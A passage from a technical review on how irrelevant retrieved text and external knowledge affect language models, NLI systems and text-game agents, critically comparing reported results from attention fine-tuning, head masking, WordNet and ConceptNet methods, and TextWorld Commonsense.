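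$$\ln\frac{1}{1-\varepsilon},$$

which is 0.05 for an error of 5%. Cutting the weight of an irrelevant token to a hundredth, relative to the relevant ones, takes a gap of 4.6. The same matrix $\Delta W$ therefore has to separate the two groups widely and treat all relevant tokens almost identically.

This is a condition that fine-tuning would have to meet, but it doesn't prove that fine-tuning can't meet it. It also assumes that the original attention pattern was the best one for the relevant tokens. Fine-tuning might find a better pattern, or use some heads to filter and others to reason. Liu and colleagues reply, plausibly but not conclusively, that a network with limited capacity does worse when it has to do both jobs, and that changing the heads so much would make the model forget what it had learned.

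Their remedy passes the change in score through a function $g$, so that the new score is $x_i^{\top}Wx_j + g(x_i^{\top}\Delta W x_j)$. The value of $g(x)$ is the larger of $\xi\tanh(x)$ and $x$ for positive inputs, and the smaller of the two for negative inputs. With $\xi = 5$, inputs of −1 and 1 become −3.8 and 3.8, which widens the gap between them from 2 to 7.6. Inputs of 2 and 3 become 4.8 and 5.0, which brings two relevant tokens closer together. Above 5 the function has no effect, so the model can still favour a few tokens strongly. In training they use a smooth approximation and increase $\xi$ gradually from zero.

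They fine-tuned models on several thousand questions from each of five datasets. The prompts contained the gold documents and three irrelevant ones that a retriever had ranked highly. These are the results for Llama-3.1-8B with $\xi = 5$:

| Dataset | No fine-tuning | Ordinary fine-tuning | Fine-tuning with $g$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 52.4% | 65.7% | 67.6% |
| TriviaQA | 52.1% | 72.6% | 74.5% |
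| HotpotQA | 61.4% | 86.1% | 87.1% |
| 2WikiMultihopQA | 53.7% | 95.3% | 97.3% |
| ASQA (long answers) | 42.0% | 42.3% | 47.2% |
| Average | 52.3% | 72.4% | 74.7% |

Ordinary fine-tuning raised the average by 20 points, and the new function added another 2.3. The function also added 1.6 to 2.6 points on average for three models when the prompt contained five ordinary search results, which might not include a gold document. Its benefit is consistent but small. If the structure of attention does limit ordinary fine-tuning, fine-tuning still achieved most of the improvement here. Some of the 20 points may reflect practice with the datasets' questions and answers rather than resistance to irrelevant documents, since the training and test questions came from the same datasets.

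The same paper also tests a simpler method that requires no training, which is to put the question before the documents. In most language models, a token can attend only to earlier tokens, so when the question comes last, the model processes the documents without access to the question. Liu and colleagues compared the two orders for six models on five datasets, and putting the question first gave a higher score in 27 of the 30 comparisons. GPT-4o gained between 2 and 5 points.

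### Masking attention heads at run time

Researchers can also change how a model handles irrelevant text without retraining it. Kukreja and colleagues compared runs with and without irrelevant text to select about ten intrusion heads per model, roughly 1% of all attention heads. They left out heads that also help the model find answers in useful text. Then they blocked the selected heads' attention from the last position to the added context.

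The mask removes the blocked text's contribution to a head's output, and softmax redistributes the freed attention over the remaining tokens. For example, if 20% of a head's attention was on the blocked text, the contribution of the remaining tokens becomes $1/(1-0.2) = 1.25$ times as large.

Masking recovered an average of 57% of the accuracy that four models had lost to irrelevant text on four tests. Adding one irrelevant sentence to arithmetic problems had lowered Mistral's accuracy from 66% to 38%, and masking raised it to 51%. Llama's accuracy had fallen from 64% to 47%, and masking raised it to 59%. On HotpotQA, whose prompts also contained the supporting passages, masking recovered 49% of the loss.

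The recovery figure for PubMedQA, a set of medical questions, is less certain. It is 63% in the main results but 45% in a detailed breakdown for the cases where all the interventions have results. With the lower figure, the average over the four tests would be about 52%.

The researchers chose the heads using simple factual prompts and reused them for every test. When they repeated the selection on other tasks, at least nine of the ten heads were the same. Masking more heads worked less well. Masking the twenty highest-ranked heads, some of which also read useful text, recovered only 31% of the loss.

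When the added text stated the correct answer, masking a set of twenty intrusion heads lowered the probability of that answer by at most 2.4% of its value. Masking heads that specialise in reading answers from the context lowered it by 7–17%, so the intrusion heads matter much less than these heads for using good evidence.

Masking a slightly different set of heads gave less reassuring results. In Mistral, it lowered the raw score for the correct answer by 0.083 when the context was helpful, but raised the score by only 0.001 with short irrelevant text and 0.054 with irrelevant paragraphs. In Qwen, it lowered the score with all three kinds of context.

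When a prompt contained both helpful and irrelevant text, masking all of it with the set of twenty lowered the probability of the correct answer in Llama, Mistral and Qwen. A system can restrict the mask to the irrelevant part only if it has already identified that part, which is the same problem a filter has to solve.

### Choosing between the methods

The methods differ most in how much access to the model they require:

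| Method | What it needs | Extra work per question | What it can lose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closed-book fallback | Any language model and a small NLI model | A second answer and an entailment check | Useful passages that don't clearly entail the answer |
| Benefit prediction with an internal probe | Access to the model's internal state and thousands of training questions | Two runs without writing an answer | Retrieval's benefit on questions where it wrongly predicts none |
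| Visible matrix or sentinel | A network designed and trained to use it | Very little | Useful links between facts, or a useful fact to which the sentinel is preferred |
| Training on irrelevant text | Trainable weights and suitable examples | None | Possibly some accuracy on other tasks |
| Head masking | Access to attention, and paired prompts to choose the heads | Very little | Some of the benefit of helpful text |

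Most of the gains aren't directly comparable, because they come from different models and tests. Yoran and colleagues, however, used the same base model for the fallback and for training. With top search results, the fallback beat the untrained model's closed-book score by 7.4 points on Natural Questions, 7.0 on 2WikiMultihopQA and 0.6 on StrategyQA. The model trained on mixed passages beat the closed-book score of a similarly trained model by 11.6, 24.7 and 0.3 points. Training therefore preserved much more of the benefit of good passages on the first two datasets. Both methods largely prevented harm from random passages.

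For a commercial model that a developer can't retrain or inspect, the realistic choices are the closed-book fallback and placing the question before the documents. The fallback makes sense only if the model is likely to know the answer. For questions about a company's private files or last week's news, the closed-book answer will usually be wrong, so the system gains little by rejecting a doubtful passage unless it can search again or decline to answer.

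## Results in natural language inference

In natural language inference, outside facts help most when a system has seen few training examples of the words that decide the answer. After training on hundreds of thousands of sentence pairs, most systems gain at most a few points of accuracy from these facts, and some become less accurate. The exception is BreakingNLI, an unusual test set on which some systems gained more than 10 points, though those gains are hard to interpret.

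### The test sets

SNLI, a corpus built from photo captions, has roughly equal numbers of entailment, contradiction and neutral pairs. Both sentences in a pair are taken to describe the same event, so "The president visited Alabama" contradicts "The president visited Mississippi". *Breaking NLI Systems with Sentences that Require Simple Lexical Inferences* (Glockner, Shwartz and Goldberg, 2018) reports an estimated human accuracy of 87.7%, which the best neural systems had already reached. It also cites earlier findings that a model can identify the label from the hypothesis alone, because the crowd workers' word choice and sentence length reveal it. In those cases the model doesn't need to connect the two sentences, so a fact that links them adds little.

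MultiNLI was built in the same way as SNLI but covers more genres. One of its test sets uses the genres in its training data and the other uses new ones, so comparing results on the two can show whether external facts help more with unfamiliar text.

SciTail contains 27,026 pairs based on science exams. Each hypothesis combines a question with its correct answer, and the premise is a sentence retrieved from a text collection. The only labels are entailment and neutral. Outside facts seem more likely to help on SciTail than on SNLI, because SciTail is far smaller and contains factual statements instead of descriptions of scenes.

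Glockner and colleagues built BreakingNLI to test whether systems can recognize how words are related. They took premises from SNLI's training set and replaced one word in each to make a hypothesis. Changing "The man is holding a saxophone" to "The man is holding an electric guitar" gives a contradiction, and changing "very sad" to "very unhappy" gives an entailment. Every replacement word occurs in SNLI's training data, so a system trained on SNLI is not being tested on new words. People label an estimated 94.1% of the pairs correctly. ESIM, a neural network that uses no outside facts, scored 87.9% on SNLI and 65.6% on BreakingNLI.

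The labels in BreakingNLI are very uneven, however. Of its 8,193 pairs, 7,164 are contradictions, 982 are entailments and only 47 are neutral. A program that always answered "contradiction" would score 87.4%. Because of this imbalance, Glockner and colleagues advise against using the dataset as the main test of an NLI system.

### Facts in place of training examples

KIM, the system that turns WordNet relations into five features, is an extension of ESIM. It can use the features at three points: when it aligns the words of the two sentences, when it compares each word with its counterpart (local inference), and when it combines these comparisons into a judgement about the whole pair (composition). Chen and colleagues tested each point separately after training on only 0.8% of SNLI's training set, or about 4,000 pairs:

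| Where the WordNet features enter | Accuracy on SNLI |
|---|---|
| Nowhere (ESIM) | 62.4% |
| Alignment | 66.6% |
| Local inference | 70.3% |
| Composition | 63.4% |
| All three | 72.6% |

Most of the benefit came from local inference, which alone added 7.9 points. This makes sense because local inference determines whether "wheat" and "corn" are compatible, while alignment only pairs the two words.

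The benefit shrank quickly as the training data grew. With 4% of the training set or more, only the features at the local inference step still brought a significant gain. With the full set, KIM scored 88.6% on SNLI and ESIM 88.0%. The difference is statistically significant but amounts to about 59 of the 9,824 test pairs. On MultiNLI, KIM raised accuracy from 76.8% to 77.2% for familiar genres and from 75.8% to 76.4% for new ones. The gain was slightly larger on new genres, as expected, but the difference between the two gains is too small to mean much.

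An analysis by Glockner and colleagues suggests why the facts lose their value. They grouped BreakingNLI pairs by how many contradictions in the training set contained the same two words, one in the premise and the other in the hypothesis:

| Training contradictions with the same two words | ESIM's accuracy |
|---|---|
| 0 | 40.2% |
| 1–4 | 70.6% |
| 5–9 | 91.4% |
| 10–49 | 92.1% |
| 50–99 | 97.5% |
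| 100 or more | 98.5% |

ESIM needed only a few examples of a word pair to learn most of the information WordNet could have provided about it. A large training set contains those examples for common pairs, which make up most of ordinary test sets. WordNet facts remain useful for rare pairs. On BreakingNLI, KIM scored much higher than ESIM on countries (70.8% against 25.4%) and nationalities (73.5% against 35.9%). On colours, which are frequent in SNLI, ESIM scored 96.1% and KIM only slightly more.

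### A noisy graph beside a good text model

ConSeqNet, the system that Wang and colleagues built for SciTail, combines a text network with a separate network for ConceptNet concepts. Its results show how differently the same noisy graph can behave with and without the sentences. These are accuracies on the development set:

| Concepts in the graph | Average per premise | Graph only | Graph and text | Either the graph or the text model is right |
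|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mentioned in the sentence | 9 | 72.3% | 87.2% | 92.5% |
| Also those on two-step paths between them | 23 | 71.7% | 87.3% | 91.6% |
| Also all one-hop neighbours | 369 | 68.2% | 87.3% | 93.1% |

One-hop expansion lowered accuracy only when the model had the graph without the text. With the text available, the classifier had probably learned to give the graph little weight. If so, training can keep a noisy graph from lowering accuracy, but the resulting system may gain little even when the graph is clean.

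The text model alone scored 88.5% on the same pairs, more than any of the three combined models. Wang and colleagues then tried six combinations of graph network and pre-trained concept vectors, all with the small graph of mentioned concepts. These scored between 87.3% and 89.6%, and only two beat the text model. The best scored 85.2% on the test set, compared with 84.2% for the text model. Since the choice of concept vectors changed accuracy by up to 2.3 points, a gain of one point is weak evidence that the facts themselves helped. Adding WordNet features like KIM's to the same text model raised its score by just 0.1 points.

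Wang and colleagues nevertheless use their results to dispute a conclusion of *Can a Suit of Armor Conduct Electricity?* (Mihaylov, Clark and colleagues, 2018) that knowledge from ConceptNet isn't useful for science questions. They cite the last column of the table, which shows that accuracy would rise from 88.5% to between 91.6% and 93.1% if an oracle could choose the right answer whenever the text model or the graph model had it. The one-hop graph model correctly answered about 40% of the pairs that the text model got wrong, so the graph must contain information that the text lacks.

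But SciTail has only two labels, so random guessing would correct about half of the text model's errors and bring the oracle to about 94%. The least accurate graph also got the highest oracle score, as one would expect if part of the score comes from lucky guesses. The one-point gain on the test set is better evidence for their view, but it doesn't settle the question. ConceptNet may also hold useful facts that ConSeqNet couldn't use, since its graph networks ignore the relations between concepts.

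### Filtered graphs with four text models

KES, which filters the one-hop graph with Personalized PageRank, works with any text model that produces a vector. Kapanipathi and colleagues tried it with four. Each cell gives accuracy with text alone and then with the contextual subgraph added:

| Text model | SciTail | MultiNLI | SNLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| match-LSTM | 82.5% → 82.2% | 71.3% → 71.7% | 83.6% → 83.9% |
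| match-LSTM with BERT | 89.1% → 90.7% | 78.0% → 76.7% | 85.8% → 86.0% |
| HBMP | 81.4% → 83.5% | 69.3% → 68.4% | 84.6% → 83.8% |
| Decomposable attention | 76.6% → 72.4% | 64.9% → 71.9% | 79.3% → 85.6% |

The graph raised accuracy in seven of the twelve cases and lowered it in five. Most changes were under 2.2 points, but those for decomposable attention, an early model that compares the two sentences word by word, were larger in all three columns.

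The graph's large gain on SNLI probably comes more from a weak baseline than from the added facts. Kapanipathi and colleagues measured 79.3% for the model without a graph, but Glockner and colleagues got 84.7% with the version in AllenNLP, the software library both groups used. Against that figure, the gain would be 0.9 points instead of 6.3.

The 4.1-point loss on SciTail is harder to explain. Kapanipathi and colleagues suggest that the graph does harm there because the premise and hypothesis share so many words, but two of the other text models gained on the same pairs. Irrelevant neighbours are unlikely to be the cause, because this model used the strictest threshold, which added an average of only three concepts per pair that the sentences didn't mention. The loss may come from combining the two networks, or from concepts that the sentences do mention.

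The KES results also don't show how much the filter helped, because Kapanipathi and colleagues never ran KES with the whole one-hop graph. ConSeqNet's results suggest that KES might have done no worse with the whole graph, at least on SciTail.

The path-based system by Fadnis and colleagues comes closer to a test of filtering, because it improved on text alone only after they limited the length of the paths. Using both the concepts and the relations along each path, the system scored 84.8% to 85.4% on SciTail and 84.0% to 84.9% on SNLI, depending on how it weighted the graph's edges. The text model alone scored 82.5% on SciTail and 83.6% on SNLI. Dropping long paths therefore seems to have helped, which is plausible because a path of 20 steps can connect almost anything. But the paper gives no figures for the version without the limit, so the size of the effect is unknown.

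The path system's gain on SciTail also depends on the baseline. A text model of the same type scored 84.2% in the ConSeqNet experiments, and using that score as the baseline would reduce the gain from nearly 3 points to about 1.

In the path results on SciTail, a version that used only the relation labels scored at least 85.0%, while the best version that used only the concepts scored 84.7%. ConSeqNet does not use these labels, and KES treats every ConceptNet edge as the same type, so both discard information that seems to matter.

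### The large gains on BreakingNLI

On BreakingNLI, outside facts changed accuracy much more. All of these systems were trained on SNLI:

| System | Source of facts | Text alone | With facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| KIM | WordNet | 65.6% | 83.5% |
| KES with match-LSTM | ConceptNet | 65.1% | 78.7% |
| KES with match-LSTM and BERT | ConceptNet | 59.4% | 77.6% |
| Path-based system | ConceptNet | 65.1% | 69.7% |
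| KES with HBMP | ConceptNet | 60.3% | 63.6% |
| ConSeqNet | ConceptNet | 65.1% | 61.1% |
| KES with decomposable attention | ConceptNet | 51.3% | 59.8% |

(Kapanipathi and colleagues give KIM's score as 83.1%, and Fadnis and colleagues give 87.4%. Both Glockner and colleagues and KIM's developers give 83.5%, and one of those developers, Qian Chen, ran the test.)

KIM did best, using the smallest and narrowest source of facts, WordNet. WordNet stores exactly the relations that BreakingNLI tests, such as opposites and words that share a broader term. KIM also applies each relation directly to the two words it links, while the other systems have to find it among the other facts in a graph.

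ConSeqNet lost 4 points, which Kapanipathi and colleagues call surprising. A possible reason is that the two sentences in each BreakingNLI pair differ by one word, so their lists of concepts are almost identical. A network that receives these lists without the relations between the concepts might predict entailment because the lists overlap.

The baseline also matters for the HBMP result. *Sentence Embeddings in NLI with Iterative Refinement Encoders* (2018), which introduced HBMP, reports 65.1% on BreakingNLI without outside facts, higher than the 63.6% that Kapanipathi and colleagues measured with them.

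A more basic problem is that the labels are uneven. A program that always answered "contradiction" would score 87.4%, higher than any of these systems. The systems weren't trained to expect so many contradictions, since SNLI's training data is balanced. But any change that makes a system answer "contradiction" more often when two similar words differ will raise its score, even if it hasn't learned which words exclude each other.

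KIM shows some sign of favoring "contradiction" as an answer. It beat ESIM in the 13 word categories where most pairs are contradictions, and did worse only in the 14th, synonyms, where the right answer is usually entailment. Accuracy on synonyms was 99.7% for ESIM and 92.1% for KIM. KIM got about 70 more synonym pairs wrong than ESIM did, but roughly 1,500 more pairs right in the other categories. Most of its improvement looks real, because a blanket preference for "contradiction" would have lowered its accuracy on synonyms far more.

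KES is harder to judge. Its network treats a ConceptNet edge between opposites the same as an edge between synonyms, so it can only tell them apart by the concept vectors it starts with. It could have learned that two different but connected words usually mean a contradiction, a rule that works well on this test set but poorly in general. Accuracy for each label would settle this, but Kapanipathi and colleagues report only overall accuracy.

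Fadnis and colleagues argue that the test favours KIM and KES in another way. Many of the word pairs that BreakingNLI swaps, such as "red" and "blue", are direct neighbours in ConceptNet, so a system that looks one step away will find the link it needs. They also object that KIM draws on the same sort of word database that produced the test. This objection is weaker than it sounds, because Glockner and colleagues took most of the replacement words from websites for English learners. Only one category, 706 pairs of opposites, came from WordNet, and KIM scored lower on those pairs (78.8%) than on the other opposites (86.5%).

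Glockner and colleagues also wrote a simple rule that looks up the original word and its replacement in WordNet. It labels a pair "entailment" for synonyms or a broader replacement, "neutral" for a narrower one, and "contradiction" for opposites or words that share a broader term at most two steps away. Without any training, it scored 85.8%, more than KIM. It got all 60 pairs of planets right, while KIM got only 5% of them. The necessary facts were evidently in WordNet, so either KIM's five features left them out or the network hadn't learned to rely on them. The rule works only because exactly one word has changed, so it would be of little use on ordinary sentence pairs.

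### Facts added to BERT

BERT and similar models learn a lot about words before they see any NLI data, which could make outside facts unnecessary. ExBERT, which adds ConceptNet triples to BERT, suggests that some benefit remains. These are the results that Gajbhiye and colleagues report, all for the smaller of BERT's two standard sizes:

| Model | SNLI | SciTail |
|---|---|---|
| BERT | 90.5–90.8% | 92.5% |
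| MT-DNN (BERT trained on several tasks at once) | 91.1% | 94.1% |
| ExBERT with ConceptNet | 91.5% | 95.2% |
| ExBERT with Aristo Tuple (science facts) | – | 95.9% |

As with KIM, the gain is larger on the smaller training set, at 2.7 to 3.4 points on SciTail compared with about 1 point on SNLI. The extra 0.7 points from Aristo Tuple also suggest that the content of the facts matters.

The scores for BERT and MT-DNN come from other papers. ExBERT also has additional attention layers and a different classifier, and there is no run of ExBERT without facts or with random ones, so the comparison doesn't separate the effect of the knowledge from that of the larger network. MT-DNN gained 1.6 points on SciTail over plain BERT without a knowledge graph, so better training alone can produce a gain of about this size.

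ExBERT provides some evidence that too many facts can reduce accuracy. On SNLI, its accuracy peaked at 11 facts per sentence pair and fell when Gajbhiye and colleagues added more. They attribute the low number to SNLI's short and simple sentences, which give the system little to match facts against. The drop could come from the larger number of facts or from the lower relevance of the additional ones.

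### Large language models and ConceptNet

Large language models already contain much of what is in the ConceptNet knowledge graph, at least for common words. *Semantic Abstraction for Natural Language Inference* (Torres-Moreno and Hermosillo-Valadez, 2026) tested whether the graph still helps by adding its triples to the prompts of six small open models from Google, Meta and Microsoft.

The system sorts the triples into four groups by what each one implies for the answer. The first group contains links from a premise word to an equivalent or broader word in the hypothesis, such as "dog" to "animal", which support entailment. The second contains opposites and other incompatible words, such as "dog" and "cat". The third contains links to a more specific word in the hypothesis, such as "person" to "man". The fourth lists hypothesis words with no link to the premise. The system asks the model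 for an answer once with each group, and a decision tree trained on labelled pairs combines the four answers into one.

To see which part of this helped, they ran several versions on 1,104 pairs designed to test a range of language skills. Each pair is labelled as entailment or not:

| Information in the prompt | Llama 3.2 | Phi-3 Medium |
|---|---|---|
| No facts | 60.0% | 76.8% |
| ConceptNet triples without grouping | 59.8% | 77.3% |
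| All groups in one prompt | 61.5% | 77.4% |
| Separate prompts and a decision tree | 63.5% | 77.9% |

Adding ungrouped triples barely changed the results. Llama 3.2 classified two fewer pairs correctly, and Phi-3 Medium classified five more correctly. Grouping the triples helped Llama 3.2 a little, perhaps because the prompt then included an explanation of what the relations meant for the task.

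The full method did much better on some of the standard test sets, especially with weaker models. Llama 3.1 rose from 63.1% to 74.7% on SNLI and from 66.4% to 78.0% on SciTail. Phi-3 Medium, which already scored 87.4% on SNLI, didn't improve significantly. On RTE, an older set of entailment pairs, four of the six models showed no significant change.

It is unclear how much of this comes from ConceptNet. When Torres-Moreno and Hermosillo-Valadez replaced the tree with a simple majority vote on another dataset, the four answers combined were about as accurate as the model without facts, or less accurate. They argue that the tree could find a pattern in the answers only because the groups consistently supplied useful information. But the pattern could also come from a bias in the model. If a model answers "entailment" too often, a tree trained on labelled pairs can learn to correct this regardless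 of which facts the model was given.

The results by label are compatible with this. On the 1,104 pairs, Llama 3.2's score, which combines precision and recall, rose from 54.3 to 64.1 for pairs without entailment and fell slightly for pairs with entailment. Isolating the effect of the facts would require training the same kind of tree on four answers from prompts without ConceptNet triples.

### Facts that the model writes itself

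A language model can also write a fact for each sentence pair, which avoids having to find one in a graph. Such a fact comes from a model's weights, so it isn't strictly external knowledge, but it can be irrelevant in the same way. Jayaweera, Yanqui and Dorr (2025) tested this in *Commonsense on Demand*, using Llama-3.1-70B and gpt-oss-120b on 2,000 pairs from each of SNLI and ANLI. ANLI has longer premises, and its creators wrote the pairs to mislead models.

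Each model first wrote one sentence of common-sense knowledge for the pair, then chose a label in a separate session with that sentence in the prompt. The table gives accuracy without and then with the added sentence:

| Correct label | SNLI, Llama | SNLI, gpt-oss | ANLI, Llama | ANLI, gpt-oss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entailment | 96.0% → 98.3% | 86.3% → 93.5% | 73.3% → 85.4% | 65.8% → 80.2% |
| Contradiction | 53.4% → 65.6% | 47.5% → 69.0% | 63.3% → 65.8% | 63.9% → 76.0% |
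| Neutral | 57.1% → 31.5% | 95.8% → 73.9% | 51.4% → 36.9% | 76.1% → 43.0% |
| All pairs | 69.5% → 65.9% | 76.8% → 79.2% | 63.3% → 63.8% | 68.6% → 66.8% |

Overall accuracy rose in two settings and fell in the other two, but the pattern by label was the same in all four. The added sentences helped with entailments and contradictions but hurt performance on neutral pairs, where accuracy fell by 14 to 33 points.

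Two examples show how this happens. In one, a person rests above a metro entrance, and the hypothesis is that someone is near a metro station. The model first labeled the pair neutral because the premise puts the person above the entrance, not near it. Given the generated sentence that a person near a metro entrance is probably near a station, it correctly changed its answer to entailment. In the other, a woman helps a girl with an experiment, and the hypothesis is that a mother is helping her child. Given the generated sentence that a mother is typically a woman who helps her child, the model wrongly switched from neutral to entailment. The sentence is true, but it doesn't establish that the woman is the girl's mother.

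The instructions probably made the problem worse because they called for the knowledge "necessary to understand the relationship" between the two sentences, which presupposes that there is one. A neutral pair is often best left without an added fact, but the model had no option to leave the sentence out. The two conditions also used differently worded prompts, and only the prompt without facts included a request for an explanation, so the added sentence may not account for the whole difference.

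This weakness would hardly show on BreakingNLI, where only 47 pairs are neutral. A system that mislabels neutral pairs as entailment or contradiction loses almost no accuracy there.

Jayaweera and colleagues also tested a selective version, in which a judge model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, rated how helpful each generated sentence was from 1 to 10. If the rating reached a threshold of 8 or 9, the system used the answer given with the sentence; otherwise, it used the answer given without it. Accuracy was 3.9 to 8.5 points higher than without facts in all four settings, and most of the accuracy loss on neutral pairs disappeared.

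The judge, however, was given the correct label along with each pair. For the mother and child, it could give the sentence a low rating because the correct label was neutral. Jayaweera and colleagues describe this version as an approximation of an oracle and acknowledge that such ratings are usually unavailable in practice. The gains therefore indicate roughly what a very good relevance filter might achieve, but not whether one can be built without access to the labels.

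They also use the ratings to measure how factual the generated sentences are, and conclude that Llama writes more incorrect sentences than correct ones. But the judge was asked about helpfulness, and a true statement can be unhelpful, as the one about mothers was. Between 38% and 64% of the sentences counted as helpful at the stricter threshold of 9, depending on the model and dataset. So even when a model writes facts for a specific pair, a large share of them may not help with it.

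In these two studies, adding common-sense knowledge still helps the models with some pairs, mainly those where the premise settles the answer but the model interprets it too literally. All of the models are well behind the strongest ones of late 2026, which may need such help less often. The newer models might also be better at recognising when a true statement doesn't settle the answer, but neither study tests this.

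## Results in decision tasks

Common-sense facts have helped agents in simple text games, but most of the benefit disappears as the games get harder. Language-model agents usually draw on other outside material, such as records of earlier tasks or lists of tools. Wrong or outdated entries in those records seem to do more harm than irrelevant ones. Irrelevant details in medical exam questions can do a lot of harm, mainly when they hint at a wrong answer.

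### The kitchen and cooking games

The 2020 warning that too many facts can overwhelm an agent is based largely on one kitchen game. Murugesan and colleagues gave the player 10 objects to tidy away and added 5 distractors.

Four agents played a text-based game. One picked commands at random, and another used only the game's text. The other two also received ConceptNet facts. The full-graph agent had all the facts about the game's objects from the start, while the gradual agent received facts about each object only after encountering it. Over 5 runs of 500 episodes (complete games), the gradual agent did better than the text-only and full-graph agents.

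Murugesan and colleagues attribute the full-graph agent's weaker result to the amount of knowledge. However, their example graph has only slightly more than 20 concepts and about as many links, whereas one-hop expansion adds hundreds of concepts to a single sentence. Irrelevant concepts could still dilute the relevant ones, because the agent averages the vectors of all the concepts.

Another plausible explanation is that the gradual graph also records the agent's progress. In the follow-up paper's account of the same game, the full graph comes from a list of entities drawn up before play, while the gradual graph comes from what the agent has seen. If "apple" is in the gradual graph, the agent has already found the apple. The full graph never changes, so it contains no such record and its average is the same at every step. The agent could work out what it has seen from its summary of earlier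 text, but the gradual graph makes this much easier.

A simple experiment could separate the two explanations by giving the agent the full graph with each concept marked as seen or not yet seen. If the gap closed, the amount of knowledge wouldn't be the cause. Another version could reveal the concepts gradually without any links between them, but Murugesan and colleagues ran neither experiment. The game was also unusually favourable to ConceptNet, because an expert built it by hand from ConceptNet's facts.

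The cooking experiment used 20 games in which the player has to collect one ingredient and prepare a meal. Every agent with a graph did better than the text-only agent. The best one had no ConceptNet facts but was given the true state of the game, including where everything was. Among the agents that combined ConceptNet with a graph of the game state, releasing the facts gradually again worked better than supplying them all at once.

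Common sense was little help here because the ingredient was always in the same room as the player. In the hardest version, which Murugesan and colleagues describe but didn't test, the game scatters three ingredients at random over six rooms, so knowing where food usually belongs wouldn't help much either. The result is a good example of facts that don't fit the task. It doesn't show that the facts did harm, because the winning agent had perfect information about the game. A fairer test would compare two agents that gradually build the same picture of the game, one with ConceptNet and one without, but Murugesan and colleagues don't rank those two in their discussion.

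### TextWorld Commonsense

The follow-up paper introduced a larger set of games, TextWorld Commonsense, in which the player tidies a house. It has 8 types of room, 56 pieces of furniture and 190 objects, or 872 counting variants with adjectives such as "dirty". To avoid favouring ConceptNet, Murugesan and colleagues took the objects from vocabulary pages for English learners. Annotators who checked the solutions accepted an object's intended location in 669 of 700 judgements and rejected a similar but unintended one in 253 of 300.

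Easy games have one object, medium games two or three, and hard games six or seven, sometimes spread over two rooms. The test games come in two sets, one with objects from the training games and one with new objects. Play stops after 50 moves.

At each step, the agent matches the noun phrases in the text to ConceptNet and adds them to the concepts it has already seen. Murugesan and colleagues tried three rules for choosing facts about these concepts:

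| Rule | Facts it retrieves |
|---|---|
| Direct connections | Every ConceptNet link between two concepts seen so far |
| Contextual direct connections | Only links between an object and a container or piece of furniture |
| Neighbourhood | All direct links, plus every ConceptNet neighbour of each concept and the links to it |

Suppose the agent has seen an apple, a refrigerator, a table and a chair. The first rule would keep a link between "table" and "chair", which doesn't help with tidying. The second would drop that link but keep the one between "apple" and "refrigerator". The neighbourhood rule would keep both links and add concepts such as "fruit".

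The rule that links only objects to containers worked best. This is fairly direct evidence for filtering, because the agent was otherwise the same. But it comes from only 3 runs on the medium training games, and the rule leaves fewer facts as well as more relevant ones, so either change could explain the result.

The winning rule can't have worked by supplying many answers, because it uses only direct links, and just 12.2% of the correct object–location pairs match a single ConceptNet triple. Another 30.5% are two steps apart, and 66.1% of all pairs lie within three steps. The path from "cap" to "hat rack", for example, takes three steps, through "head" and "hat". The neighbourhood rule can connect more objects to their locations, but it did worse, presumably because of the other facts it brings in.

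### Hand-picked facts and word vectors

Murugesan and colleagues also selected facts by hand to see how much the agent could gain from better retrieval. Separately, they replaced the agent's ordinary word vectors with Numberbatch vectors, which are trained on both text and ConceptNet and so give the agent some of ConceptNet's knowledge without retrieval.

The table shows the average number of moves, followed by the share of available points. "Retrieved" facts are those chosen by the object–container rule.

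| Agent | Easy | Medium | Hard | Medium, new objects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text only | 17.6 / 0.86 | 38.0 / 0.74 | 49.2 / 0.54 | 43.7 / 0.52 |
| With retrieved facts | 14.2 / 0.89 | 34.7 / 0.78 | 48.5 / 0.51 | 41.0 / 0.56 |
| With hand-picked facts | 13.7 / 0.92 | 29.3 / 0.88 | 46.4 / 0.54 | 40.0 / 0.71 |
| Numberbatch | 11.8 / 0.96 | 27.1 / 0.85 | 44.2 / 0.57 | 34.5 / 0.80 |
| Numberbatch with retrieved facts | 14.4 / 0.93 | 25.1 / 0.87 | 43.3 / 0.45 | 33.4 / 0.71 |
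| Numberbatch with hand-picked facts | 13.4 / 0.92 | 23.5 / 0.91 | 42.9 / 0.52 | 30.1 / 0.84 |

On medium games with familiar objects, the agent given retrieved facts took 3.3 fewer moves on average than the text-only agent. This difference could easily be due to chance, because each agent's results had a standard deviation of more than 6 moves over ten runs, so the standard error of the difference is about 2.8 moves. Hand-picked facts reduced the average by another 5.4 moves, which is less likely to be due to chance.

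However, the people who picked the facts knew the solutions. They looked up the shortest ConceptNet paths between each object and its correct location, then pruned the result. Their selection is therefore less noisy than the automatic one and much more likely to contain the answer. The gain shows how much results could improve with better retrieval, but not how much of that improvement would come from filtering alone.

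Numberbatch alone helped more than retrieved facts at every level. On easy games, adding retrieved facts to it raised the number of moves from 11.8 to 14.4. On hard games, adding them cut the score from 0.57 to 0.45, although the agent used slightly fewer moves. Hand-picked facts also lowered the hard-game score, from 0.57 to 0.52, so irrelevant facts are probably not the only problem. The additional graph network may be hard to train in only 100 episodes.

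The graph agents use Numberbatch vectors for their concepts even when the rest of the network uses ordinary ones, so part of the benefit credited to retrieved facts may come from these vectors.

None of the agents did well on the hard games, where most runs ended at or near the 50-move limit. With new objects, the six agents in the table scored from 0.22 to 0.29 on these games, and facts made almost no difference. People came close to the smallest possible number of moves at every level, which is two for an easy game.

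### More facts, or better use of them

ConceptNet rarely links an object directly to its correct location, so *Commonsense Knowledge from Scene Graphs for Textual Environments* (2022) gave the same agent facts from labelled images, which record where things are. *DiffG-RL* (Tanaka, Kimura and Tatsubori, 2022) then measured how many of the needed facts such an agent finds. On hard games with new objects, matching names exactly found 23 of the 357 needed facts.

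Their own system accepts a triple if both of its concepts are similar in meaning to something in the game. It keeps only triples that link an object to a possible location, and replaces their words with the game's own. This found 343 of the 357 facts, though about 94% of the triples it retrieved were unnecessary:

| Agent | Needed facts found | Triples retrieved | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Game state only, no common-sense facts | – | – | 0.33 |
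| Exact matching | 6.4% | 896 | 0.25 |
| Matching by meaning | 96.1% | 5,414 | 0.26 |
| Matching by meaning, facts tied to each object | 96.1% | 5,414 | 0.35 |

Finding nearly all the needed facts hardly changed the score. The agents in the second and third rows did worse than the agent without common-sense facts, which is one of the few results in text games where adding facts seems to leave an agent worse off. However, on easy and medium games with familiar objects, the exact-matching agent scored 0.06 higher than the one without facts.

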